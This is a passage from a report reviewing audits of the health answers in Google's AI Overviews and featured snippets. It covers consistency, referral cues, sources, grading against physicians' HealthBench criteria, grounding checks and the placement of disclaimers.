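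The sources a search returns may depend more on the user's device than on their city. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment and compared the sources. They divided the number of sources that appeared both times by the number that appeared at least once, so two identical lists would score 1. With the same device and city, overviews scored 0.66 and ordinary results 0.78. Changing the city barely lowered the scores, but switching between a phone and a desktop computer cut them to 0.55 and 0.69. Even trivial wording changes, such as "what's" for "what is", altered an overview's sources considerably. An audit that runs each query once therefore records only one of several answers that people were getting that day.

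Auditors save the pages because Google's answers can change. Hu's team stored the full code of each page, so anyone who doubts a grade can check the answer the coders saw.

People then grade the answers, and at least two of them grade the same sample separately to check that they are applying the same rules. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading. If nine answers in ten contain no advice to see a doctor, two coders who mark nine in ten that way at random will still agree 82% of the time. Hu's team used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

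α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 or more is reliable, while scores from about 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Hu's coders scored 0.98 on whether an answer was relevant, 0.84 on whether it had a referral cue, and 0.74 on whether two answers were consistent, the audit's best-known and least reliable measure. The 0.84 is also less certain than it looks because it comes from only 30 answers, about three of which would have had a cue at the rate the team eventually found.

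### Snippets before AI Overviews

The early audits of snippets were small. Scull (2020), in *Dr. Google Will See You Now*, looked at the sources of the snippets and knowledge panels for the ten most popular health searches of 2018 and found that their quality varied. Hu's team later cited the study as evidence that most of the sources, such as the Mayo Clinic, were reliable, while a pharmacist, Nguyen (2021), in *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks*, cited it as evidence that some were unreliable. Ten searches are too few to generalise much from either way.

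Nguyen graded the answers in Google's snippets to six standard questions about ten common prescription drugs. Google produced snippets for most of the questions, and two pharmacists compared 46 of the snippets with official American patient guides. On a scale from 1 (under 25%) to 5 (100%), the snippets averaged 2.40 for accuracy and 1.87 for completeness. All eight snippets on how to take a drug got the lowest score on both.

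The snippets were probably better than these scores suggest. A few sentences can't cover everything in an official guide, so low completeness was almost guaranteed. Nguyen defined accuracy as the "amount of factual information" and attributed the low scores partly to answers that were too general, so a vague but true sentence could count as inaccurate. The finding on how to take a drug is still worrying, because someone starting a new medicine needs the details.

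The most alarming results come from Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*. Between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, they ran ten queries with the region set to the United Kingdom, combining "what to do" and "how to help" with each of five emergencies. From each results page, they collected any snippet at the top and up to ten answers from the "People also ask" list, for a total of 98 answers. They excluded 66, mostly for not addressing the query, then removed duplicates and compared the remaining 27 with the Red Cross's international first-aid guidelines.

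Only three of the 27 clearly told the reader to call the emergency services. All three gave the American number, 911, although the search region was the UK, where the number is 999. Birkun and Gautam also used the same checklists to grade the web pages that the answers came from.

| Emergency | Answers graded | Checklist steps fully covered: answers | Checklist steps fully covered: source pages | Clear instruction to call for help: answers | Clear instruction to call for help: source pages |
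|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 9 | 12.7% | 47.6% | 0 | 6 |
| Chest pain | 3 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 1 | 3 |
| Choking | 5 | 0% | 45.7% | 0 | 4 |
| Not breathing | 4 | 8.3% | 41.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure | 6 | 19.5% | 44.4% | 0 | 6 |

For 23 of the 27 answers, the source page clearly said to call for help, but Google's software usually omitted that instruction when it copied the passage. This is strong evidence that extraction causes errors of omission, although the pages were also far from complete. The changes to snippets that Google had already announced in 2022 addressed disputed facts and false premises, so they would not have fixed these omissions.

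Birkun and Gautam also judged that 18 of the 27 answers contained advice that was either potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person. Some of it was plainly bad, such as taking baking soda for chest pain. They also counted tourniquets for bleeding and rescue breaths for someone who isn't breathing, because these are techniques for trained helpers. They included rolling a person onto their side during a seizure, which the CDC's guide recommends. The figure of 18 therefore depends on which guideline the auditors used and isn't a count of dangerous answers. It is easier to dispute than their finding about missing advice to call emergency services.

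At most ten of the original 98 answers, one per query, could have been snippets at the top of the page. Readers have to tap a question to see the others. The audit is also mainly of historical interest now, because an AI Overview often takes the top position.

### How often each box appeared

In Hu's audit, an overview appeared on 1,272 of the 1,508 pages (84%) and a snippet on 490 (32.5%). Both appeared on 322.

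The 84% covers only pregnancy and baby care queries that began with a question word, which were about a fifth of the queries on those subjects in the Bing collection. Grossman and colleagues sent Google 5,000 queries from the same collection, on all subjects and in whatever form people had typed them, and got overviews for 51.5%. Xu and colleagues got overviews for only 26.6% of trending health searches in 2026, most of which were probably short.

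Wording also affected how often snippets appeared. They came up for 48% of the negative versions of the yes/no questions but only 25% of the neutral ones, so a parent who asks whether something is unsafe is much more likely to see one. Hu's team found no significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the overview in 118 cases where all three versions produced an overview (p = 0.08). This is mildly reassuring, but with a p-value that low, a link might well show up in a larger sample.

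### When the two boxes disagreed

The coders judged the answers inconsistent on 32.3% of the 322 pages with both boxes. Google usually highlights part of each answer, and the share rose to 40.7% when the coders compared only the highlighted parts. People who skim may therefore see more conflict than people who read the full answers.

| Type of disagreement | Full answers | Highlighted parts only |
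|---|---|---|
| Flat contradiction, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatch, such as different conditions or a different reading of the question | 11.8% | 14.9% |

The two boxes can contradict each other about safety. For the query "is it unsafe for me to eat feta when pregnant?", the overview stated that it can be unsafe, while the snippet listed feta among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. Both answers could be defended if the overview referred to unpasteurised feta and the snippet to pasteurised, but a reader who doesn't know the difference can't reconcile them.

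The overview called lunch meat generally safe in pregnancy and recommended heating it, while the snippet said deli meat isn't safe. On feta, the overview was the more cautious of the two, so a pregnant woman couldn't protect herself by always believing the same box.

Many of the other disagreements are much milder. For a question about when babies can start eating cereal, the overview gave an age of around six months, while the snippet listed infant cereals among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months. The coders counted this as a numerical mismatch, but both statements can be true, since a baby who starts at six months can still eat cereal at seven. For "how to bring up a newborn baby", the overview described raising a child and the snippet described how to lift one. Neither answer is wrong, but the parent probably wanted only one of them.

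The overall rate of a third also depends on the mix of questions, which the team had balanced by type. Numerical mismatches affected 57.4% of pairs for questions beginning with "when", and flat contradictions occurred only for yes/no questions, where they affected 11.1% of pairs. For a pregnant woman asking whether something is safe, the 11.1% is more relevant than the overall 1.8%, although it comes from only about six pages.

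The disagreement rate can be very different from the error rate. When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, incomplete or about something else, but the comparison doesn't show which. If one box was wrong on each page with a flat contradiction and every other box was right, about 1% of the 644 boxes would be wrong. If instead one box was wrong on every page with any disagreement, the figure would be 16%. The true rate could be lower than 1%, because even a contradiction like the one about feta may be due to a missing condition. It could also be higher than 16%, because two boxes can agree and both be wrong.

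### Relevance and highlighting

Both boxes usually answered the question. The coders rated 96.6% of overviews and 88.7% of snippets highly relevant, and only about 1% of either had low relevance. Google highlighted something other than the most relevant part in 4.5% of overviews and 10.5% of snippets.

Poor highlighting can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. One answer about whether brie is unsafe in pregnancy said to avoid "all mould-ripened soft cheeses with a white coating". Google highlighted the description of the cheeses but not the words "should avoid". The seizure snippet had left out the warning that introduced its list of things not to do, but here the warning was still in the box, so anyone who read the whole sentence would have seen it.

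### Advice to see a professional

Only 10.6% of overviews and 7.2% of snippets contained a referral cue. The coders called a cue explicit if it said that consulting a professional was necessary or important, and implicit if it presented this as an option. About 9% of overviews and 4% of snippets had an explicit cue.

The gap between the boxes is probably real but small. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if every answer were independent, but they weren't, because the sample included three versions of many questions. The two boxes also appeared on only partly overlapping sets of pages, so some of the gap may come from differences in the questions.

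A low rate is not necessarily bad. Hu's team acknowledge that no established standard exists for which queries should have a cue. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts usually doesn't need one. A pregnant woman who asks about Alka-Seltzer, which contains aspirin, has a much better reason to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. If both of them saw advice to call someone, overviews would add to the needless calls that French poison centres have complained about.

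The more useful figure would be the share of answers with a cue among the questions that need one. To get it, clinicians would have to mark those questions before anyone looked at the answers. Gemini may add cues more often when the stakes are higher. In Hu's results, explicit cues appeared in 13% to 21% of overviews for the reworded yes/no questions, many of which were about the safety of foods and medicines, but in no more than 9% for any type of question in the main sample. Even so, most overviews on the reworded questions had no explicit cue. Google said that the overviews The Guardian criticised recommended seeking expert advice. That may be true, but such advice was not typical of the overviews in this audit.

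### Sources behind the boxes

Hu's team report that business and shopping sites supplied 12% of snippets and 8% of ordinary results, a statistically significant difference. This finding is much weaker than it appears, because the commercial service they used to classify websites put NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information service, under "Business". NHS Inform was the largest "business" source of snippets, supplying about 15 of the 47. Without it, the shares are about 9% and 7.4%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

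The team's own ratings are a better guide. Two team members classified the 144 most frequently used sites by hand. Low-credibility sites, such as shops and social media, made up 9% of snippet sources, 17% of overview sources and 35% of ordinary results. Both boxes therefore drew on more credible sites than the results below them, and snippets had the most credible sources. But an overview can draw on several pages, so a poor source may have contributed only a sentence.

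### The overviews that Google hid

In 157 cases, the saved page code contained an AI Overview that Google didn't display. Some of these pages had a banner saying that none was available for the search, and others had no banner.

The hidden overviews were worse on average than the visible ones. The coders rated 16% of the hidden overviews as low in relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Where there was also a snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content.

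This suggests that Google sometimes checks an overview after Gemini has written it, as well as deciding beforehand whether the query should get one. If all 157 came from the main set of 1,508 searches, Google hid about one in nine of the overviews it generated. Checking the finished text could be a valuable safeguard, because nobody can tell from the query alone whether Gemini will misread a page.

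But the pattern doesn't show what Google checks for. Google may have judged the quality of each answer, or it may have blocked sensitive topics such as abortion and vaccination, where the answers happened to be worse. Technical failures might also have hidden some overviews. The check still let through the overviews that disagreed with a snippet on about 104 pages. Hu's team also can't say how many good answers the check removed, since they didn't grade medical accuracy.

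The practice may have changed since. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that only seven of 55,393 searches returned a hidden message that no overview was available. But two-thirds of their queries were about sport or entertainment, and Xu's team was not looking for hidden answers as Hu's team was.

Readers may still see a featured snippet when an overview is hidden. By Hu's figures, 168 of the 236 pages with no visible overview (71%) had a snippet, compared with 25% of the pages with a visible overview. Google vice president Rajan Patel confirmed part of the explanation in January 2026, saying that Search sometimes falls back to a snippet if it can't generate an overview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026) adds that the snippet can look like an AI Overview, and Patel agreed that the display should be clearer. A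 reader could then credit or blame AI for a passage that Google copied from one website.

### Is the overview the safer box?

Hu's audit favours the overview on some measures and the snippet on others.

| Measure | AI Overview | Featured snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant to the question | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Most relevant part highlighted | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Any referral cue | 10.6% | 7.2% |
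| Sources with low credibility | 17% | 9% |

None of these is a measure of medical accuracy, because an answer can be relevant, or end with advice to see a doctor, and still be false. The audit therefore gives no good reason to think that Google made health searches safer or more dangerous by moving from snippets to overviews. But the audit and the emergency instructions missing from the first-aid answers both undermine the idea that snippets were safe and overviews are less so.

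Overviews also appeared on 2.6 times as many pages as snippets in this sample, so if the two were equally likely to be wrong, overviews would have produced 2.6 times as many wrong answers. But without overviews, some of the people who saw them would have seen a snippet, and others would have had to choose among the ordinary results, where the sources were worse.

To settle the question, clinicians would need to grade both boxes from the same page without knowing which was which. Later auditors, including Agnoli and colleagues, graded overviews against physicians' criteria but did not grade snippets the same way. If the decline in snippets that Law measured in 2025 has continued, new pages with both boxes are also becoming harder to find. Hu's team have released their data, so doctors could start with the roughly 104 inconsistent pairs.

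## Audits of AI Overviews against medical standards

Hu's team did not grade whether the answers were medically right. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues did so on a much larger scale. They sent 3,611 health questions to Google and marked each AI Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions, so the low score doesn't mean that most of the advice was wrong.

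### The questions and the marking schemes

The questions came from OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Agnoli's team kept the English conversations about a health problem that a clinician could feasibly answer, and dropped administrative tasks such as writing a patient note.

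Each question has its own list of criteria, typically about 12. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. About 70% of the criteria describe something a good answer should contain, and the rest something it should avoid. One criterion, for example, gives seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections.

Suppose that criterion belongs to a question about a child with a cold. The scheme also gives five points for listing signs that the child needs a doctor, and subtracts six for recommending an adult dose of a painkiller. The maximum is then 12 points. An overview that says only that antibiotics don't work on viruses would score 7, or 58%, without containing a false sentence. If it also recommended the adult dose, it would score 1, or 8%.

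Physicians wrote the criteria but did not grade the overviews. There were 41,180 criteria to check, so the researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each overview met each one. A second AI model, HallOumi, checked grounding. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the overviews without links and did not give HallOumi the physicians' criteria, so the study measured medical quality and grounding separately.

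### What the overviews scored

An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, even though the researchers classed a fifth of them as high-risk. This rate is more than double the 44.1% that Ahrefs found for medical queries, as reported by Search Engine Journal. The difference is probably because HealthBench questions are long and detailed.

| Measure | Overviews it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
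| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% of points |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of points |
| Communication quality | 1,628 | 64.7% of points |
| Referred the reader with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% of overviews |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% of overviews |
| Made a claim that physicians had said to avoid | 2,065 | 22.2% of overviews |

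Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. The average overview fell about 46 percentage points short. If that split applies to it, it lost about 41 of those points for leaving out correct statements and 5 for making wrong ones. Overviews also missed nearly four-fifths of the points for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expected.

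The overviews fell short mostly on the details of each case. Some of HealthBench's criteria are general and recur across many conversations. Overviews met 91% of the general criteria for accuracy or completeness, but only 43% of the criteria written for one particular question. This probably also explains why overviews scored 76.7% for accuracy and completeness combined on questions with two or three criteria, but 35.7% on questions with eight or more. More than half of the relevant criteria in the short lists were general, compared with 9% in the long lists.

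AI Overviews did best on emergencies. Of the 413 overviews that GPT-4.1 checked for appropriate urgency, about 392 passed and 21 failed, though that would still be a poor record for an emergency telephone line. In Birkun and Gautam's audit of first-aid answers from snippets, only three of 27 clearly told the reader to call for help. The two audits used different questions and rules, but the gap is so large that some of it is probably real progress. The result also suggests that referral cues were rare in Hu's audit (about one overview in ten) because most of the questions were not urgent.

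### Three ways to count errors

GPT-4.1 found factual errors in 6.6% of overviews using the general check and 22.2% using the more specific check. Both figures come from the same set of overviews, but the questions GPT-4.1 was given and the answers it assessed differed between the two checks.

The general check is a single criterion requiring that the answer contain no factually incorrect information. GPT-4.1 had to grade everything in the overview using medical information from its training. Only 861 overviews had this criterion, and about 57 failed it.

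For 2,065 overviews, physicians had named at least one specific claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, such as a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Here GPT-4.1 only had to look for the named claims, which is a much easier task. About 458 overviews, or 13% of all 3,474 graded, contained at least one such claim.

The 6.6% figure is too low because the general check missed errors. Agnoli and colleagues report that 28% of the overviews that passed it still made a mistake that physicians had foreseen. But the 22.2% figure covers only questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake. Mistakes may be more common on those questions, so the figure may be too high for health questions in general.

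The true error rate could be higher or lower than 13%. That figure counts the other 1,409 overviews as free of errors, when some surely weren't, but GPT-4.1 may also have flagged claims that the overviews didn't make. If it checked an overview for three forbidden claims and wrongly marked each as present 3% of the time, it would flag about 9% of good answers. The actual false-alarm rate on these criteria is unknown, because the researchers validated GPT-4.1 only on HealthBench's general criteria.

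The 22.2% includes every overview that broke any accuracy criterion with negative points, however mild, and the paper doesn't separate small errors from dangerous ones. For detailed questions like these, a reasonable working estimate is that about one overview in eight contains a claim that physicians had warned against, but the share that could injure someone is probably smaller.

### Which questions went worst

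HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, and the researchers grouped these themes by the harm a poor answer might do. The scores below combine accuracy and completeness. The last column covers only the overviews for which physicians had named a claim to avoid.

| Theme | What a good answer has to do | Score | Made a claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | Recognise how urgent the problem is | 62.0% | 13.0% |
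| Responding under uncertainty | Admit where the evidence is unsettled | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Suit a layperson or a professional | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Response depth | Give enough detail for a decision | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Health data tasks | Prepare records or documents | 35.8% | 16.4% |
| Context seeking | Notice missing details and ask for them | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Global health | Fit local conditions and guidelines | 19.5% | 18.3% |

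The researchers classed emergency referrals and response depth together as high-risk, so overviews surprisingly did better on riskier questions. Once they removed every criterion about seeking care, the high-risk score dropped from 52.4% to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium-risk questions. Google's system is good at telling people to get help, but much less reliable at giving them the medical details they need to make a decision.

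The low score for global health may be partly due to the study's design. The researchers set Google's location to the United States for every question, so Google had little reason to apply another country's guidelines unless the question named that country. Context seeking is also a hard test for answer boxes, which seldom include clarifying questions for the user.

### Where the overviews got their sources

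For each question, the researchers compared the pages cited in the overview with Google's top five ordinary results, leaving out videos. Only 44.4% of those top results were cited in the overview. Overviews that cited anything had 8.5 sources on average, enough to include all five.

The mix of sites differed between the ordinary results and the overview citations. Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic and Britain's NHS together supplied about 17% of the ordinary results but only 10% of the citations. The commercial health sites WebMD, Healthline and Ubie supplied about 3.5% of the results and 5% of the citations. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, was the largest source in both, with about 12%. Some of the difference could come from the longer list of citations, which has to reach beyond the few sites that dominate the top five. Comparing only the first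 five citations would have been fairer.

Software then scored every readable page on six standard criteria for health websites, such as whether the page shows a date, lists its references or discloses who paid for it. Pages cited in overviews scored slightly lower than top results on four criteria and about the same on the other two. The largest gap was in who was responsible for the page. A qualified person or recognised institution was responsible for 59% of cited pages and 64% of top results.

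A five-point gap is little cause for concern, and the criteria measure openness rather than truth. Overviews with higher-scoring sources did very slightly better against the physicians' marking schemes under one set of criteria and very slightly worse under the other. The comparison leaves out Reddit and Quora threads, which the researchers could not retrieve properly. If forums appear more often among the overviews' sources than among the top results, the overviews' sources were worse than these figures suggest.

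Hu's team found the opposite on pregnancy questions, where overviews drew on more credible sites than the ordinary results. The audits rated credibility differently, but a likely reason for the conflicting results is that Agnoli's team compared overviews with only the top five links, which are probably more credible than those further down. Overview sources could easily be a little less credible than the top links and much more credible than the rest.

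### How many statements the sources supported

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point in an overview as one statement, which gave 24,060 of them.

| Type of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Supported by a page cited for it | 23.8% |
| Not supported by the pages cited for it | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |
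| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |

Only the statements in the first two rows were checkable, and HallOumi classified 47.1% of those as supported. To see how strict it was, two people judged 100 statements and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi's results matched theirs on 51 of the 67 (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 (90.9%), so it often classified statements as unsupported when people found support for them.

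Those rates allow a correction. If the true share of supported statements is p, HallOumi should report 76.1% of p, plus the 9.1% of unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts. Setting that total equal to the 47.1% it actually reported gives:

p = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%. Because it depends on just 100 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

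HallOumi checked each statement only against the pages linked to it, so a true sentence with the wrong link counted as unsupported even if another source in the same overview backed it. Other rules favored Google. A paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed. A statement with one unreadable source could count as supported if another of its sources backed it, but it could never count as unsupported.

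The result is much worse than Xu and colleagues' finding that 11% of claims were contradicted or unmatched in overviews for trending searches. Agnoli's team point out that those searches were simpler. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because HallOumi classified only 52.2% of statements as supported even on the questions with the fewest criteria. The two teams also used different AI models as judges and divided the text differently, so the true rate for health questions is still uncertain.

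Overall, 9.4% of the overviews had no sources, and the share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, where a reader might most want to check.

### Why well-sourced answers were no more accurate

Overviews whose statements were better supported did not score higher on the physicians' criteria (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

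Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The cited pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't help.
- Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages Google retrieves.
- Google's system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it.

Their data can't separate these. To do that, researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without access to the pages.

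Another explanation is that most of the lost points were for missing content, which grounding can't detect. An overview that made one well-supported statement and stopped would have perfect grounding but a very low score for completeness. The grounding measure is also noisy for any single overview, since those with citations had only about four checkable statements each. This noise makes weak relationships hard to detect, though a weak one (0.06) did appear on shorter questions.

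An overview with good links may still omit an important warning. But checking a particular claim against the cited pages can still help, because the correlation is based on whole answers. For example, a parent who finds that none of those pages mentions keeping the child awake has some reason to doubt that advice.

### Long questions, an AI grader and three days of data

HealthBench is a test for chatbots, and its questions don't look much like searches. Half were longer than 31 words, and the longest was 899 words. 40% were originally conversations with several messages, so the researchers joined the user's messages into one string, separated by vertical bars.

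The researchers therefore repeated the main analyses on the 1,714 questions that were a single message of 44 words or fewer.

| Measure | All questions | Shorter questions |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Checkable statements supported, before correction | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Top five results also cited | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Overviews with no sources | 9.4% | 5.8% |

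Apart from the missing sources, very little changed, which is good evidence that the strange format didn't cause the poor scores. But 44 words is still long for a search, and the results for shorter questions don't include the share of answers that made a claim they should have avoided. The audit is more relevant to people who type a full description of their problem than to those who type a short query such as "lft reference range".

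The AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, scoring 0.707 to their 0.681 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a modest standard, because physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The test also covered only the 34 general criteria for which HealthBench has physicians' grades. Criteria written for a single conversation made up 85% of those in the audit, and the researchers had no human grades for any of them.

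HealthBench's marking schemes also favour longer answers. The physicians wrote them for chatbots, whose replies were slightly longer than the average overview, and within the audit longer overviews tended to score a little higher (a correlation of 0.14). The 21.6% for completeness therefore partly reflects the format. Answer boxes don't all need to cover 12 points, and three clear sentences may be better for someone with a simple question. A more useful score would count only omissions that could change what the reader does, such as failing to mention a symptom that requires a trip to hospital.

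Agnoli's team collected the data between 16 and 18 September 2026 and ran each question once. With thousands of overviews, the averages should not depend much on chance, but Google can change the system at any time. The team advises treating its figures as comparisons, not absolute measures of quality. The finding that omissions far outnumber stated errors is much more reliable than the exact percentages, because a moderately unreliable grader or a different set of questions would not easily reverse a ratio of eight to one.

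### Audits with physicians as graders

Physicians who grade the answers themselves can handle far fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education* (Ho, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 questions about three voice disorders, such as "How is vocal tremor diagnosed?" Two voice specialists and a trainee rated an AI Overview, an answer from ChatGPT-4o and the matching text from the charity Dysphonia International, without knowing which was which.

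| Average rating out of 5 | AI Overview | ChatGPT-4o | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.56 | 4.40 | 3.88 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.63 | 4.63 | 2.67 |
| Safety | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.50 |
| Average length in words | 174 | 248 | 138 |

The overviews ranked last for accuracy and safety. The gap between them and the charity's text could be due to chance, but ChatGPT did clearly better than the overviews on both measures. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says the overviews were significantly more accurate than the charity's text.

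Even the clear differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Those values are consistent with an analysis that treated each source as having 48 separate ratings, but each source gave only 16 answers, which were each rated three times. The graders also saw the three sources in the same order for every question, so they may have learned to recognise the style of each. ChatGPT's answers date from August 2024, and both products have changed a great deal since. The study is still a useful check on the larger audit, because the overviews also looked mediocre when human graders rated answers to ordinary short questions.

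Audits of chatbots have also found answers that are accurate but incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were consistently accurate but contained only 61.1% and 73.8% of the relevant information, respectively. Both chatbots were most accurate and least complete when asked what precautions to take with the drug, so a patient could read an accurate answer and still not know how to handle the pills safely.

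*A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* graded the accuracy and safety of answers to questions about shingles separately. Every chatbot had a good median score for accuracy, but the study classed 66 of the 230 answers as potentially unsafe. Many of these did too little to send patients to a doctor when the infection might have reached the eye, the ear or the nervous system. Others left out precautions about medicines or didn't explain how vaccine advice differs in pregnancy.

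The choice of questions can change such figures a lot. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in which researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. A failure rate of about half under those conditions is weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions. The 22.2% in Agnoli's audit is similarly weak evidence about questions without a known trap.

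### Search engines compared with language models

None of these audits shows whether a person would have done better with ordinary search results. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) came closer by testing four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes/no questions, such as whether evening primrose oil helps eczema. The correct answers came from the medical consensus.

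For the search engines, software picked the most relevant passage from each of the top 20 pages, and a language model classified each passage's answer as yes, no or neither. The pages gave the correct answer 50% to 70% of the time, and most of the others gave no clear answer. Of the pages that gave a clear answer, 80% to 90% were correct.

The language models answered about 80% of questions correctly when given no web pages, but accuracy varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. A prompt that steered the models towards reputable sources generally worked best, but GPT-4 still answered only 68% of one set of 50 questions correctly with it.

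The researchers also simulated two kinds of reader. The "lazy" reader accepted the first page with a clear answer, while the "diligent" reader waited for three clear answers and took the majority view. The diligent reader went through about five results, compared with fewer than two for the lazy reader, but did no better. Both generally did worse than the language models. However, the simulated readers could not favor a hospital's page over a blog, so the result shows only that counting answers is a poor way to check them.

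Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results, which is roughly how an AI Overview works. The accuracy of an old model, text-davinci-002, rose from 36% to over 70% on one set of questions. On questions about Covid, which the models already answered well, four of the five did worse with the extra text. Most of the changes were too small to be statistically significant with only 50 questions in a set, but the passages clearly could change an answer, for better or worse.

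Models hardly ever failed when all three passages they were given were correct, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong. This doesn't prove that the incorrect passages caused the errors, because some questions are hard for everyone. On the questions that every model got wrong, only 4% to 23% of the top ten search results were correct, compared with 50% to 60% overall. Retrieval is therefore likely to help least on the questions that models most often get wrong.

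This study tested models that are several generations old and did not include AI Overviews. A yes/no test also can't detect omissions. A model that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a drug works would get full marks even if it didn't mention that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy, while HealthBench would take that omission into account. This is one reason 80% in one study and 38.2% in the other can both be fair.

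### Why a search summary may do worse than a chatbot

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, although their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing details. According to Agnoli and colleagues, overviews in September 2026 scored slightly higher for accuracy than the models in the original HealthBench paper, but lower for completeness than the best of those models. Those models were older than the Gemini model behind the overviews, so performing about as well as they did is a modest achievement.

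*Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* tested more recent chatbots by grading their diet plans, in Turkish and English, against a weighted checklist. For Turkish-speaking patients with one condition, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 covered about nine-tenths of the checklist. When a patient had two conditions with conflicting guidelines, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.84 out of 1 for resolving the conflict and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.78, while two Gemini models were among those that scored between 0.52 and 0.69. These scores don't predict how well AI Overviews would do, because a diet plan gives a model far more room than an answer box. But they suggest that the limits of current AI don't fully explain why overviews leave out details.

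The most obvious handicap of a search summary is that it is short. A chatbot can also ask for missing details before giving advice, but an overview normally doesn't. Drawing on web pages can be another disadvantage if the pages are poor, as the Covid questions suggest.

AI Overviews may also miss the best clinical sources. The NHS's *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode implications for knowledge and library services* notes that they can't use evidence behind a paywall, such as BMJ Best Practice, a subscription guide for clinicians. The testers found that summaries answering the kind of questions a clinician might ask were broadly sensible but not specific enough for safe practice. A doctor can look up the missing dose or exception in the subscription guide, but most patients don't have access to it and may not realise that anything is missing.

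## Whether warnings, referrals and citations protect readers

Patients who can't tell that an answer is wrong or incomplete need some other reason to be careful with it. Google can keep the answer and add a warning that AI makes mistakes, links to sources, marks on doubtful statements, or a prompt to consult a professional. These measures help only if readers notice them and then do something different, such as opening a page or phoning a pharmacist.

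### Where Google puts its warning

In February 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews showed no disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. According to *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the story, readers had to tap "Show more" and go to the end of the expanded text to find one. The note, in a smaller, lighter font, said that the overview was "for informational purposes only", that readers should consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

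Google had promised that overviews would "inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". Google didn't deny the disclaimer's position or small size, but a spokesperson replied that overviews have a clear disclaimer and frequently mention seeking medical attention in the text itself, "when appropriate". The audits give this reply mixed support. Agnoli's team checked for urgency and found that overviews usually referred readers appropriately, but in Hu's audit of pregnancy and baby care, few overviews had any referral cue.

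Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher, told The Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and so discourages them from tapping "Show more". If she is right, the readers who most need the warning are the least likely to reach it. Google hasn't published how many people expand an overview, but as a hypothetical example of Fogg's model, if one in ten people noticed a warning and half of those became more careful, it would affect only 5% of people. Since August 2026 some overviews have opened fully expanded on desktop, which saves the reader a click but presumably leaves the warning at the bottom.

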